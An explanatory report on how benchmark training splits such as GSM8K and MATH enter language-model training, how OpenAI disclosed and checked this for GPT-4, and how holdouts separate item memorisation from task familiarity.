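# Benchmark training splits in a model's training data, and how to read the resulting scores

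## What do training split, few-shot and benchmark-specific tuning mean?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare language models. Many benchmarks have a training split, which the makers publish for models to learn from, and a test split, which they reserve for scoring. Traditionally, a researcher trains a model on one benchmark's training split and then reports its accuracy on the test split.

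Developers train general-purpose language models on a very large body of text, for many uses at once, and some developers include benchmark training splits in that text. OpenAI did so for GPT-4 with two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. The resulting score comes from a model that has trained on material from the benchmark but was not specially trained for it. Interpreting such a score correctly requires a few terms, which GSM8K can illustrate.

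### GSM8K and MATH

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a paper from OpenAI, introduced GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Paid writers composed the problems and explained the solutions in ordinary sentences, and other workers solved the problems again to check them. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 7,473 problems in the training split and 1,319 in the test split.

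Here is an invented problem of the same kind, with its solution:

> A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each. She sells 30 rolls in the morning and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does she pack?
>
> She bakes 4 × 12 = 48 rolls. After the morning she has 48 − 30 = 18 rolls left. She packs 18 ÷ 6 = 3 bags. Answer: 3.

The grading program checks only the final number, but the worked lines matter a great deal for training. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the full solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. It solved 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly.

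They also told the writers not to reuse settings or templates, and enforced this with a similarity check. If a dataset repeats one template with new names and numbers, many test questions are near-copies of training questions, so a good test score is weak evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar problems.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder benchmark of 12,500 high-school competition problems, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each problem has a step-by-step solution and a final answer that a program can check. On a sample of 20 problems, a university student who disliked mathematics got 40% right and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

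### Where a training split can enter a model

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, describes this stage as learning from a massive body of text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one).

Annealing is the last phase of pre-training. During it, the learning rate, which sets how far each example shifts the parameters, falls towards zero, and the developer gives selected data more weight. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) counts annealing as part of pre-training, while Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, put it in a separate stage called "mid-training".

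Supervised fine-tuning comes next and uses a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Problems with one checkable answer suit this well because a program can assign the reward. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) follows the published recipe of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute AI2, and lists reinforcement-learning datasets with GSM and MATH in their names. A training split can therefore enter at any of the four stages, or at several.

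Within a stage, the developer draws text from a training mix, a weighted combination of sources. A source's weight is the share of training tokens drawn from it. If a source has *n* tokens and weight *w*, and training runs for *T* tokens, the model goes through the source about *wT/n* times. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives these figures for GPT-3. Filtered web pages had 410 billion tokens and a weight of 60%, so in a run of 300 billion tokens GPT-3 was trained on 0.6 × 300 / 410 = 0.44 of them. It went through Wikipedia, which had only 3 billion tokens, 3.4 times.

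A benchmark's training split is tiny compared with the rest of a model's training data. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the GSM8K training split supplied 2.74 million tokens to OLMo 2's mid-training data, within a mathematics portion of 10.7 billion, or roughly one token in 3,900. AI2 used that portion once in its 50-billion-token mix, twice in the 100-billion one and four times in the 300-billion one. If every source in the portion was repeated equally, OLMo 2 models were trained on the same GSM8K problems one, two or four times, depending on the mix. In the rest of this report, "exposure" means both how much of a benchmark, or of material derived from it, a model was trained on and how many times.

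### Two traditional ways of reporting a score

In few-shot prompting, the evaluator puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the test question and lets the model continue. The model's parameters do not change. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, usually drawn at random from the task's own training split. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) notes that five examples are customary for GSM8K. So even an ordinary few-shot score makes some use of the training split, but only a handful of its problems and only during testing.

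Benchmark-specific tuning means training the model further on a benchmark's whole training split to do well on that benchmark. Cobbe and colleagues tuned their baseline on the GSM8K training split alone, going through it 20 times.

The two procedures can give quite different scores for the same model. In 2021 tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 3.0% on MATH with a few-shot prompt and 5.6% after fine-tuning. The 175-billion-parameter version scored 5.2% with a few-shot prompt, so fine-tuning raised the score slightly more than a thirteenfold increase in size did. All of these scores are very low by present standards, and the comparison is only of historical interest.

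A few-shot score is meant to measure how well a general model handles a task it wasn't prepared for, while a tuned score measures how well the model can learn the task from thousands of examples. The tuned score is more useful to someone who wants a dedicated arithmetic solver. The few-shot score is better for predicting how the model will do on unforeseen tasks because, as Brown and colleagues argued, a model tuned on a narrow dataset may pick up accidental features of it and do worse elsewhere.

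The few-shot procedure specifies what happens at test time, but not what the model was trained on before. Brown and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote, where they left open whether a prompted model learns a new task from the examples or recognises a pattern from its training. Li and Flanigan (2023) take a stricter view in *Task Contamination*. They hold that an evaluation is no longer few-shot once the pre-training data contains training examples for the task, whatever the prompt looks like. Here, few-shot transfer has the stricter meaning of doing a task from a few solved examples in the prompt without having trained on that benchmark.

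### Degrees of exposure

Between a model that has met nothing of GSM8K and one that has met the test questions lie several intermediate cases. In order of closeness to the test:

1. **No benchmark data.** Neither split, nor anything made from them, is in the training data. Meta aimed at part of this for its Llama 3 models: *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the annealing data left out the training sets of common benchmarks, so that Meta could assess "true few-shot learning".
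2. **Data of a similar kind.** The model trains on other mathematics problems. Hendrycks and colleagues published such a collection alongside MATH, with over 100,000 Khan Academy exercises and about 5 million problems that scripts generated.
3. **Rewritten or synthetic versions of the training split.** A developer paraphrases the training problems, or has another model invent new ones from them. The prompt in *TinyGSM* (2023) presents one grade-school problem and asks for ten similar ones, each with a Python program that solves it.
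4. **Part of the training split.** The developer uses some of the problems and keeps the rest out, which is called partial holdout.
5. **All of the training split**, as one source among many in the mix. OLMo 2 is an example.
6. **A final phase devoted to the split.** The model meets these problems last and in concentrated form. Meta tried this on the side, annealing Llama 3 models on the GSM8K and MATH training sets to see what it would do. Benchmark-specific tuning is the extreme case.
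7. **The test questions themselves**, with or without their answers. This is test-set contamination.

The list is not ordered by how much each case raises a score. Millions of synthetic problems may well raise it more than a single pass over 7,473 real ones. *TinyGSM* reports 81.5% on GSM8K for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic problems. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated that plain tuning on the training split would require a model with 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80%.

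Only the last case breaks the rules. The 1,319 test questions are a sample of all the grade-school problems of this type that anyone might pose. A model with 80% accuracy on them has about 80% accuracy on the larger population, with a standard error of roughly 1.1 percentage points, provided it had no chance to learn those particular questions. If it did, its accuracy on the sample can rise while its accuracy on the population stays the same, so the first is no longer a reliable estimate of the second. Even a small amount of contamination can have a large effect. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), an experiment with models of up to 344 million parameters, including one copy of the MATH test set in pre-training lowered the models' error below the minimum that the fitted curves predicted for any amount of clean training.

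In the other cases the test questions are still new to the model, so the score remains a fair estimate of its accuracy on problems of this type. GSM8K's training split was published for this use. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) groups such practices as "training on the test task", meaning any use of knowledge about an evaluation task during training, except use of the test questions themselves. The paper states that this is not malpractice.

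Researchers disagree more about vocabulary than about the rule. Li and Flanigan call the presence of training examples in a model's training data "task contamination". Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, say that fine-tuning on a training set is "clearly not contamination" of the test set, but that it may undo a claim to zero-shot performance (performance with no examples in the prompt). Both groups accept that the training can raise the score and that a reader who assumes the model is new to the task will misread the score. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, accept the use of benchmark data to improve a model but object to the lack of documentation.

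Data that a developer regards as merely similar to a benchmark may also contain some reworded test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, OLMo 2's successor, for "semantic duplicates", items that pose the same task as a test question in different words, or a task that includes it. They found at least one for every test problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks. The usual filters, which look for matching strings of text, removed fewer than 1% of these duplicate pairs.

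### Item memorisation and task familiarity

Suppose the baker problem above is a test question that was in a model's training data, and the model answers 3. Changing the 4 trays to 5 makes the right answer 60 − 30 = 30 rolls, or 5 bags, but the model still answers 3. This is item memorisation, which means doing better on a particular question because that question was in the training data.

A second model trained on thousands of problems about eggs, bus tickets and pocket money, but not on the baker problem. It has learned to write one line per step, to account for phrases like "the rest", and to end with a single number where the grading program looks for the answer. This makes it more likely to get both versions of the baker problem right, along with every other question of the type. Task familiarity means doing better on all questions of a kind because similar questions, formats or solutions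 were in the training data.

An experiment can separate familiarity from memorisation. Spiesberger and colleagues split a benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on one half and tested it on both. The gain on the untrained half cannot come from remembering those items, so it measures familiarity. The extra gain on the trained half measures memorisation. The figures below, in percentage points, are for training on exact copies.

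| Benchmark | Gain on trained half | Gain on untrained half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | about 20 | about 20 | about 0 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 11.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 17 | 9 | 8 |

In all three, familiarity accounts for at least half of the gain. Two details make these numbers somewhat less reliable. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the worked solutions, so part of the gain may come from imitating a better solver. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data also already contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, so the "untrained" half of that benchmark was probably not all new.

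Palavalli and colleagues had found something similar with the much older GPT-2 Large. On summarisation tasks, extra pre-training on the test examples mostly helped no more than extra pre-training on as many other examples from the same dataset. Fine-tuning directly on the test examples gave the best scores, so memorisation can raise scores when the model's exposure to them is strong enough.

A model can't have memorised the items in a clean test set, but it may still be familiar with the task. Zhang and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, while the leading models of 2024 lost little or nothing. But a model trained on all 7,473 of GSM8K's training problems would be as well prepared for GSM1k as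 for GSM8K, because the two sets of problems are so similar.

People disagree about whether that preparation should count against a score. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that has seen 3 problems in the style of GSM8K and another that has seen 10,000. They argue that solving the fourth problem may take real multi-step reasoning, while solving the 10,001st can rely on something like muscle memory. This is a thought experiment, and they give no measurement for it. The preparation matters to a reader who takes the GSM8K score as a sign of how the model will reason about something else, but a user who only wants grade-school problems solved has little reason to mind.

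## What did OpenAI do with GSM8K and MATH when training GPT-4?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, its training compute and how its dataset was built, citing competition and safety, but it included a short disclosure about GSM8K and MATH.

The main text states that OpenAI used few-shot prompting for every benchmark. A footnote, the caption of the results table and a two-paragraph appendix qualify this for GSM8K. In the appendix, OpenAI disclosed that:

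- it had mixed in data from the training splits of both GSM8K and MATH, to improve GPT-4's mathematical reasoning;
- the tokens from these benchmarks were a "tiny fraction" of the training budget;
- it had held back a portion of the training data, so GPT-4 may or may not have trained on any particular example;
- it had checked the training data for GSM8K's test split;
- readers should treat the GSM8K score as "something in-between true few-shot transfer and full benchmark-specific tuning".

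OpenAI's disclosure about GSM8K and MATH is brief, but it disclosed even less about the rest of GPT-4's training data. *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open training corpus, lists what was public about that data. The list has no corpus size, and its only details on sources are that the text came from the internet and third-party providers, that most of it predated September 2021, and that GSM8K was a tiny part of the mix. The disclosure also gave other researchers a known case of training on a benchmark. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) used the GSM8K training split to try out a method for detecting what a model has trained on.

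The *Dolma* list leaves out MATH, which is easy to overlook because OpenAI's table of academic benchmarks has no MATH score and the advice on interpreting scores covers only GSM8K. Others did publish MATH scores for GPT-4. A table in Google's *Gemini* (2023) gives 52.9%, from Google's own tests, without mentioning the training data. The same table labels GPT-4's GSM8K score "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning). That label is misleading because OpenAI had trained on both benchmarks, not only GSM8K, and had described pre-training rather than supervised fine-tuning.

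### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not disclose how much of either split it used, how often it repeated the examples, or which ones it held back. It also did not say when in pre-training the examples came, whether they included the worked solutions, or whether it had generated further problems from them.

The missing number of repetitions matters because a "tiny fraction" of the training data could still include many passes over GSM8K. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 trained on a trillion tokens. If 0.001% of them came from GSM8K's training split, which has roughly 2.74 million tokens, the model went through the whole split nearly 4 times. At 0.01%, it did so about 36 times. Both percentages are tiny fractions, yet 36 passes is more than the 20 that Cobbe and colleagues used when they tuned a model on GSM8K alone. If OpenAI used only half of the split, the same percentages would mean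 twice as many passes over that half.

### Why neither traditional label fits

GPT-4's prompt for GSM8K included five solved examples, as in an ordinary few-shot test, but the model had already trained on solved problems from the same source. The same pool of writers composed the training and test problems, under the same instructions and with the same range of difficulty. Training on some of these problems makes a model familiar with the task, so the five examples may partly serve as a reminder. The result therefore isn't few-shot transfer in the strict sense.

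Mixing GSM8K into pre-training also differs from fine-tuning on it. In fine-tuning, every update in the last stage of training comes from GSM8K, and the researcher can choose the number of passes that works best for that benchmark. In pre-training, the GSM8K problems are scattered among web pages and other text. Updates from the other text keep adjusting the same parameters and may weaken whatever the model learned from the problems. OpenAI also ran its academic benchmarks on the base model, GPT-4 before reinforcement learning from human feedback, so no later stage could have specialised the model in grade-school arithmetic before the test.

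This second argument depends somewhat on when OpenAI added the problems. If it added them near the end of pre-training, as AI2 did with OLMo 2, GPT-4's training was closer to benchmark-specific tuning than the phrase "pre-training mix" suggests.

### Why "in-between" is not a numerical range

The report's results table allows a comparison with three other systems:

| System | Preparation for GSM8K | Score |
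|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model | 5 examples in the prompt | 57.1% |
| Minerva, the best few-shot rival | 8 examples in the prompt | 58.8% |
| Chinchilla, the best tuned system | fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and reranking of answers | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 | part of the training split in pre-training, then 5 examples in the prompt | 92.0% |

The phrase "in-between" describes how OpenAI prepared GPT-4, and doesn't indicate how much that preparation raised the score. It also doesn't mean that the score fell between 58.8% and 87.3%, since GPT-4 scored above both.

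The other systems are different models, so their results couldn't have given a range for GPT-4 anyway. Besides being tuned, the Chinchilla system used a separate model, trained to assess whether an answer was right, to guide its reinforcement learning and rank its candidate answers at test time.

To place GPT-4 on a scale, OpenAI would have needed two further training runs of the same model:

- **A clean run.** This repeats the pre-training with other text in place of the GSM8K and MATH examples. The resulting model takes the test with the same five-example prompt and scores *F*.
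- **A tuning run.** This takes the clean model and trains it further on the whole GSM8K training split. The resulting model scores *T*.

GPT-4's position would then be

*p* = (92.0 − *F*) / (*T* − *F*),

where 0 means that it did no better than the clean model and 1 means that it did as well as the tuned one. If *F* were 90% and *T* were 94%, *p* would be 0.5 and the training data would have added 2 points. If *F* were 70% and *T* were 94%, *p* would be 0.92 and the data would have added 22 points. Everything that OpenAI published is compatible with either case. Full tuning could have added at most 8 points to GPT-4's score, because the scale ends at 100%, but there is no similar limit on how much lower the clean model might have scored. It is even possible that *p* lies outside the range from 0 to 1, since tuning a strong model on a few thousand short solutions might not help it at all.

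Measuring how the benchmark data affected GPT-4's scores would have meant pre-training the model again without that data, which is a lot of compute for one number. OpenAI could have made a rough estimate with far less compute by training two small models, one with the benchmark data and one without, and publishing the difference. It had used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The effect may change with model size, so the estimate would not have been conclusive, but it would have been better than having none.

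The other benchmarks in the table don't settle how much the training split raised GPT-4's GSM8K score. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the score rose by 34.9 points, while the next largest rise in the table was 18.9 points, on HumanEval. The training split may have made a big difference, but GPT-3.5 also had a lot of room for improvement on GSM8K. The rise is less unusual when measured by errors. GPT-4 made 81% fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on GSM8K and 75% fewer on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions for which OpenAI disclosed no use of a training split. The prompts may have differed too. The table lists chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, for GPT-4's GSM8K score but not for GPT-3.5's.

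### How OpenAI looked for the test questions

Whatever the training split contributed, the test questions themselves had to be new to GPT-4. OpenAI tested this by matching strings of text:

1. Delete all spaces and symbols from the test questions and the training data, leaving only letters and digits.
2. Pick three stretches of 50 characters at random from each question, or take the whole question if it is shorter than that.
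3. Flag the question if any of the three stretches appears in the training data.

For GSM8K, OpenAI ran the check on 1,000 randomly chosen questions and flagged about 1% of them. It gave no separate score for the rest, but the flagged questions can have had only a small effect on the overall score. Even if GPT-4 got all of them right, its accuracy on the others would be 91.9%.

More seriously, the check may have missed some questions. OpenAI acknowledged that a small difference in wording can hide a match, and that unrelated text can produce a false one. The check also used only the questions or their context, not the answers. OpenAI did not check the data used for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but this doesn't affect the GSM8K score, which comes from the base model.

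The baker problem from the previous section shows the check's limits. Without spaces and symbols, it has 105 characters and so 56 stretches of 50. Suppose the training data contains the same problem with 5 trays instead of 4. Only 12 of the 56 stretches include that digit, so at least one of three random picks would match about 99 times in 100. Now suppose all four numbers are different. Every stretch of 50 characters includes at least one of them, so the check can never find a match, even though the problem is solved the same way.

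### Criticism of the check

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, called the method "superficial and sloppy" because it would miss a test problem with changed names and numbers. They had some evidence that GPT-4 had memorised problems. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, it regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September, around when most of its training data ended. They recommended comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), but conceded that there is no objective way to decide how similar is too similar.

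Another critique, *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* in the newsletter The Kaitchup, points out that a long bar-exam question may contain 1,500 stretches of 50 characters, so checking only three leaves most of it unexamined. The objection is good for the bar exam but weaker for GSM8K, whose questions are only a few sentences long. Any stretch will reveal a complete and exact copy of a question in the training data, so the check can miss only partial or altered copies.

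The bigger problem is that string matching can miss reworded questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to paraphrase a whole test set until string matching no longer detected it, then trained other models on the paraphrases. The GSM8K score of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters rose from 28.7% to 95.3%, above GPT-4's. The paraphrases were designed to evade string matching, so this is not evidence that GPT-4's training data contained any. But it shows that training data can be severely contaminated even when string matching finds nothing.

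Yang and colleagues also found near-copies of test problems in the benchmarks' own training splits. One GSM8K training problem and one test problem are the same puzzle about the ages of three people, with different names and numbers, despite the rule against reusing templates. In MATH, 79 test problems, or 1.58% of the test split, have a reworded version in the training split. In one pair, the first problem asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and the second asks how many are divisible by 11. OpenAI trained on part of both benchmarks' training splits, so GPT-4 may well have trained on reworded versions of some test problems, and a search for identical text wouldn't reveal it. The 79 problems could account for at most 1.6 points of a MATH score.

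Critics also questioned the length of the matching text. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) compared ways of defining a match on seven open models and 13 benchmarks, judging each definition by whether the models did better on the questions it flagged. They found that requiring matches longer than 8 tokens missed contamination that had raised scores, and concluded that many prominent model releases had probably underestimated its effect. OpenAI's 50-character requirement covers about 14 words of the baker problem, so it was probably too long by this standard. Singh and colleagues also noted that OpenAI had used a different rule for GPT-3, which needed only one matching run of 8 to 13 tokens. This makes the contamination figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4 hard to compare.

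### What can be said for it

OpenAI's method was close to normal practice in 2023. *TinyGSM*, published nine months after GPT-4, checked its synthetic problems for 13-token matches with the GSM8K test split. The researchers acknowledged that this can't catch paraphrases, but wrote that they were "not aware of better checks". Yang and colleagues had just proposed one that uses a language model to compare each test question with the most similar training examples. It did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-4.

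Matching 50 characters also remained in use. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched huge text collections for benchmark questions. They tried all the 50-character stretches that start at a word, instead of three random ones, and flagged a question when at least 80% of them matched. Only 1% to 3% of the flagged questions were false alarms. For GSM8K test questions, they found:

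- no matches in the Pile, a collection that ends in 2020, before GSM8K existed;
- 0.2% in DCLM-baseline, which ends in 2022;
- 5.5% in a web crawl from January 2025.

The dates are the best reason to believe that GPT-4 was trained on few of the GSM8K test questions. OpenAI published GSM8K in October 2021, and most of GPT-4's pre-training data ended in September 2021. Copies on the public web, reworded or not, could only have entered the training data through the small amount of later data that OpenAI acknowledged using. The argument also assumes that OpenAI, which had the test questions in its own files, kept them out when it added the training problems. The 1% overlap is unexplained. It may come from stock phrasing that test problems share with the training split, since Singh and colleagues found that repeated phrases in GSM8K can make this kind of matching unreliable.

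### HellaSwag and BIG-bench

OpenAI took more care with HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark about everyday events. It excluded the public validation set (a set for checking models during development) from the training data, and reported GPT-4's score on questions that had never been public. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on those questions and 95.6% on the validation set. The gap would probably have been larger if GPT-4 had memorised many of the public questions.

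Keeping a test set secret stops a model from memorising its items, but the model may still have practised the same task on other data. Google trained its Gemini models for a hundred extra steps on website extracts corresponding to HellaSwag's training split. The largest model then scored 96.0% on the validation set with one example in the prompt, compared with a reported 87.8% with ten examples and no extra steps. OpenAI did not disclose whether GPT-4 had trained on HellaSwag's training split or the web pages behind it, so GPT-4's HellaSwag score can't confirm few-shot transfer, even though the test set was secret.

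During its contamination check, OpenAI found that portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, had accidentally entered the training data, so it left the benchmark out of its results. This fits the distinction between training on a training split and training on test material, but OpenAI didn't exclude every benchmark with flagged problems. It flagged 25% of HumanEval and still reported GPT-4's score of 67.0%, along with a score of 65.58% on the unflagged problems. It did not disclose how much of BIG-bench was in the training data or why it didn't report a score on the rest.

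GSM8K had no secret test set that could have played the same role. The closest substitute, GSM1k, came a year later.

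## What does holding back part of a split reveal about what a model has seen?

The chance that GPT-4 trained on a particular example from the GSM8K or MATH training split depends on what share of the split OpenAI held back and how often training drew on the rest. OpenAI published neither number. The frequency matters because a problem can be in the training mix and never be sampled. A developer that records which problems it held back can use them to measure item memorisation but not task familiarity, and an outsider without that list can learn even less.

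### The chance that a model trained on a given problem

Suppose a training split has *N* problems and the developer holds back a share *h* of them at random. The other *K* = (1 − *h*)*N* problems go into the training mix. During training, a sampler (the program that fills each batch with text) draws problems from these *K*. Let *m* be the mean number of draws per problem among the *K*. This is the number of passes, *wT/n*, from the first section, with *n* counting only the tokens in these problems.

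The chance that a given problem came up at least once follows in four steps:

1. The problem is in the used portion with probability 1 − *h*.
2. If it is, a single draw misses it with probability 1 − 1/*K*.
3. There are *mK* draws in total, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/*K*)^(*mK*). When *K* is in the thousands, this is almost exactly e^(−*m*).
4. The problem therefore comes up at least once with probability 1 − e^(−*m*), provided it is in the used portion.

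Multiplying the results of steps 1 and 4 gives

P(seen) = (1 − *h*)(1 − e^(−*m*)).

The formula assumes random sampling with replacement, so each remaining problem is equally likely to be drawn every time, no matter how often it has been drawn before.

For a split of 7,500 problems with *h* = 0.2, the developer holds back 1,500 and puts 6,000 in the mix. Two values of *m* give quite different results:

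| | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total draws | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Problems seen at least once | about 2,360 | about 5,190 |
| Share of the whole split | 31% | 69% |
| In the mix but never drawn | about 3,640 | about 810 |
| Drawn three times or more | about 90 | about 1,940 |

These settings are illustrative and are not estimates for GPT-4. When *m* is above about 4, the sampler misses fewer than 2% of the remaining problems, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from *h*. When *m* is small, most of the uncertainty comes from the sampling. If a developer published *h* alone, readers would know only that the share seen was at most 1 − *h*.

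The share seen also depends on the equal-chance assumption. Suppose that *m* still averages 2, but the sampler draws half of the remaining problems 3.5 times on average and the other half 0.5 times. The share seen then falls from 69% to 55%, because many of the draws repeat problems that have already come up.

The number of draws also differs from the number of copies in the training data. Magar and Schwartz (2022) point out in *Data Contamination* that a model trained for 50 passes over a corpus sees an example 50 times if the corpus contains it once.

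### Reading the data in order

Many training programs don't sample with replacement. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends going through every example exactly once per pass, in a different random order each time, because sampling with replacement increases the variance and makes poorer use of the data. If the number of draws equals the number of examples (*m* = 1), sampling with replacement would miss about 37% of the examples.

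A training mix can combine the two methods. In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025), the program picks a source at random according to the weights, then takes the next item from a shuffled list of that source's items, reshuffling the list when it runs out. Chance still affects how many items come from each source, but only slightly. If the expected number is 3,000, the standard deviation is about 55.

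Under this procedure, the share seen is (1 − *h*) × *m* for *m* up to 1, and 1 − *h* for anything higher. In the example above, with *m* = 0.5, the model trains on 3,000 problems, or 40% of the split instead of 31%. With *m* = 2, it trains on all 6,000 problems exactly twice, or 80% of the split instead of 69%, so whether it has seen a particular problem depends only on whether the developer held that problem back.

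### What a recorded random holdout measures

A developer can keep a list of the held-back problems and later test the model on both groups. If it chose the held-back problems at random, the groups should be equally difficult on average. The comparison is then

Δ = mean score on used problems − mean score on held-back problems,

and a positive Δ that is too large to be chance is evidence of item memorisation.

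Research on counterfactual memorisation uses the same idea. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as the difference that including one text in the training data makes to a model's performance on that text:

mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* in *S*] − E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* not in *S*].

Here *S* is a random subset of the data, *A*(*S*) is the model that results from training on it, and *M* is a measure of performance on the text *x*. E stands for the average over random subsets and training runs. To estimate the quantity, the researchers train many models on different random subsets and calculate

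estimated mem(*x*) = mean *M* of the models trained with *x* − mean *M* of the models trained without *x*.

Researchers trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters for each of three text collections, each model on a random 25% of the examples, so about 100 models had trained on any given text and 300 had not. A text's score was the difference between the two groups in how often they predicted its next token correctly. An old news announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it were right 65 percentage points more often. Two nearly identical notices about stock options scored only about 0.036, because a model that had missed one of them had usually trained on others like it.

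Nobody trains 400 copies of a frontier model for this purpose. A single run with a holdout takes far less compute, but it gives only a group average, because the developer sees how the model does on any one problem either after training on it or without training on it, never both. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, call the comparison of group means the "difference estimator" and prove that it is unbiased if the examples are independent and randomly assigned to groups. They also note that a holdout has the advantage of describing the particular model that the developer trained, while the many-model method describes what a type of model tends to memorise, averaged over training runs.

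If the holdout wasn't random, the developer may still be able to correct for a difference in difficulty. Lesci and colleagues prefer an estimator that compares how much each group has improved since just before training on the examples. Suppose a model gets 40% of the used problems and 44% of the held-back ones right before the used ones enter the training data, and 79% and 80% afterwards. The final scores alone show no sign of memorisation, but the used group improved by 39 points and the held-back group by 36, so the estimated effect of memorisation is 3 points. The method requires a version of the model saved before the exposure, and it assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved equally.

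### Why a small difference is hard to interpret

With 6,000 used and 1,500 held-back problems and accuracy around 80%, Δ has a standard error of about 1.2 points. A real effect of 1 point would therefore usually go undetected, and a few exposures may well have an effect that small.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) kept 10,000 multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks out of the training data and inserted others between 4 and 144 times. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, got 52.1% of the held-back questions right and 67.6% of those inserted four times. But a much smaller model, trained on 15 times as much data per parameter, showed no significant gap even for questions inserted 12 times. The researchers traced this to forgetting, in which the effect of earlier examples fades as training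 on new text continues.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment while retraining a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens. The gap was about 1 point for questions inserted 4 times and 19 points for those inserted 144 times. A model can therefore have trained on every used problem several times and still have a Δ near zero. Such a Δ indicates that any remaining memorisation of individual items adds little to the accuracy, but it does not show how much of the split the model has seen.

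The result also depends on what the developer measures. Magar and Schwartz trained BERT, an older language model, on labelled examples from classification benchmarks, then compared its scores on those examples with its scores on unseen ones. In one case, the model scored 15 points higher on the seen examples when filling in their labels, but less than 1 point higher on the task itself after fine-tuning.

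Written solutions to mathematics problems show a similar pattern. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained separate small models on different numbers of copies of the MATH test set. Accuracy stayed near the uncontaminated level for up to 10 copies and rose sharply at around 100, but even one copy raised the probability that the models assigned to the reference solutions. Comparing this probability as well as accuracy can therefore help a developer detect faint memorisation.

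### Why the comparison misses task familiarity

Training on 6,000 word problems also makes a model better at the 1,500 that the developer held back, because they are problems of the same kind. Let *b* be the score of an otherwise identical model trained without the split, *f* the gain from task familiarity, and *r* the extra gain on problems that the model trained on. If the model trained on all the used problems, its scores are

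- held-back problems: *b* + *f*
- used problems: *b* + *f* + *r*

and subtracting one from the other leaves only *r*. The familiarity gain cancels out, however large it is. Two invented cases give identical results:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the split (*b*) | 60% | 84% |
| Gain from familiarity (*f*) | 25 points | 1 point |
| Score on held-back problems | 85% | 85% |
| Gain from memorisation (*r*) | 2 points | 2 points |
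| Score on used problems | 87% | 87% |

Separating the two cases requires *b*, which requires a model trained without the split. OpenAI would have needed such a model to place GPT-4 between few-shot transfer and benchmark-specific tuning. The held-back problems can't replace that model, but they do provide a second clean test set.

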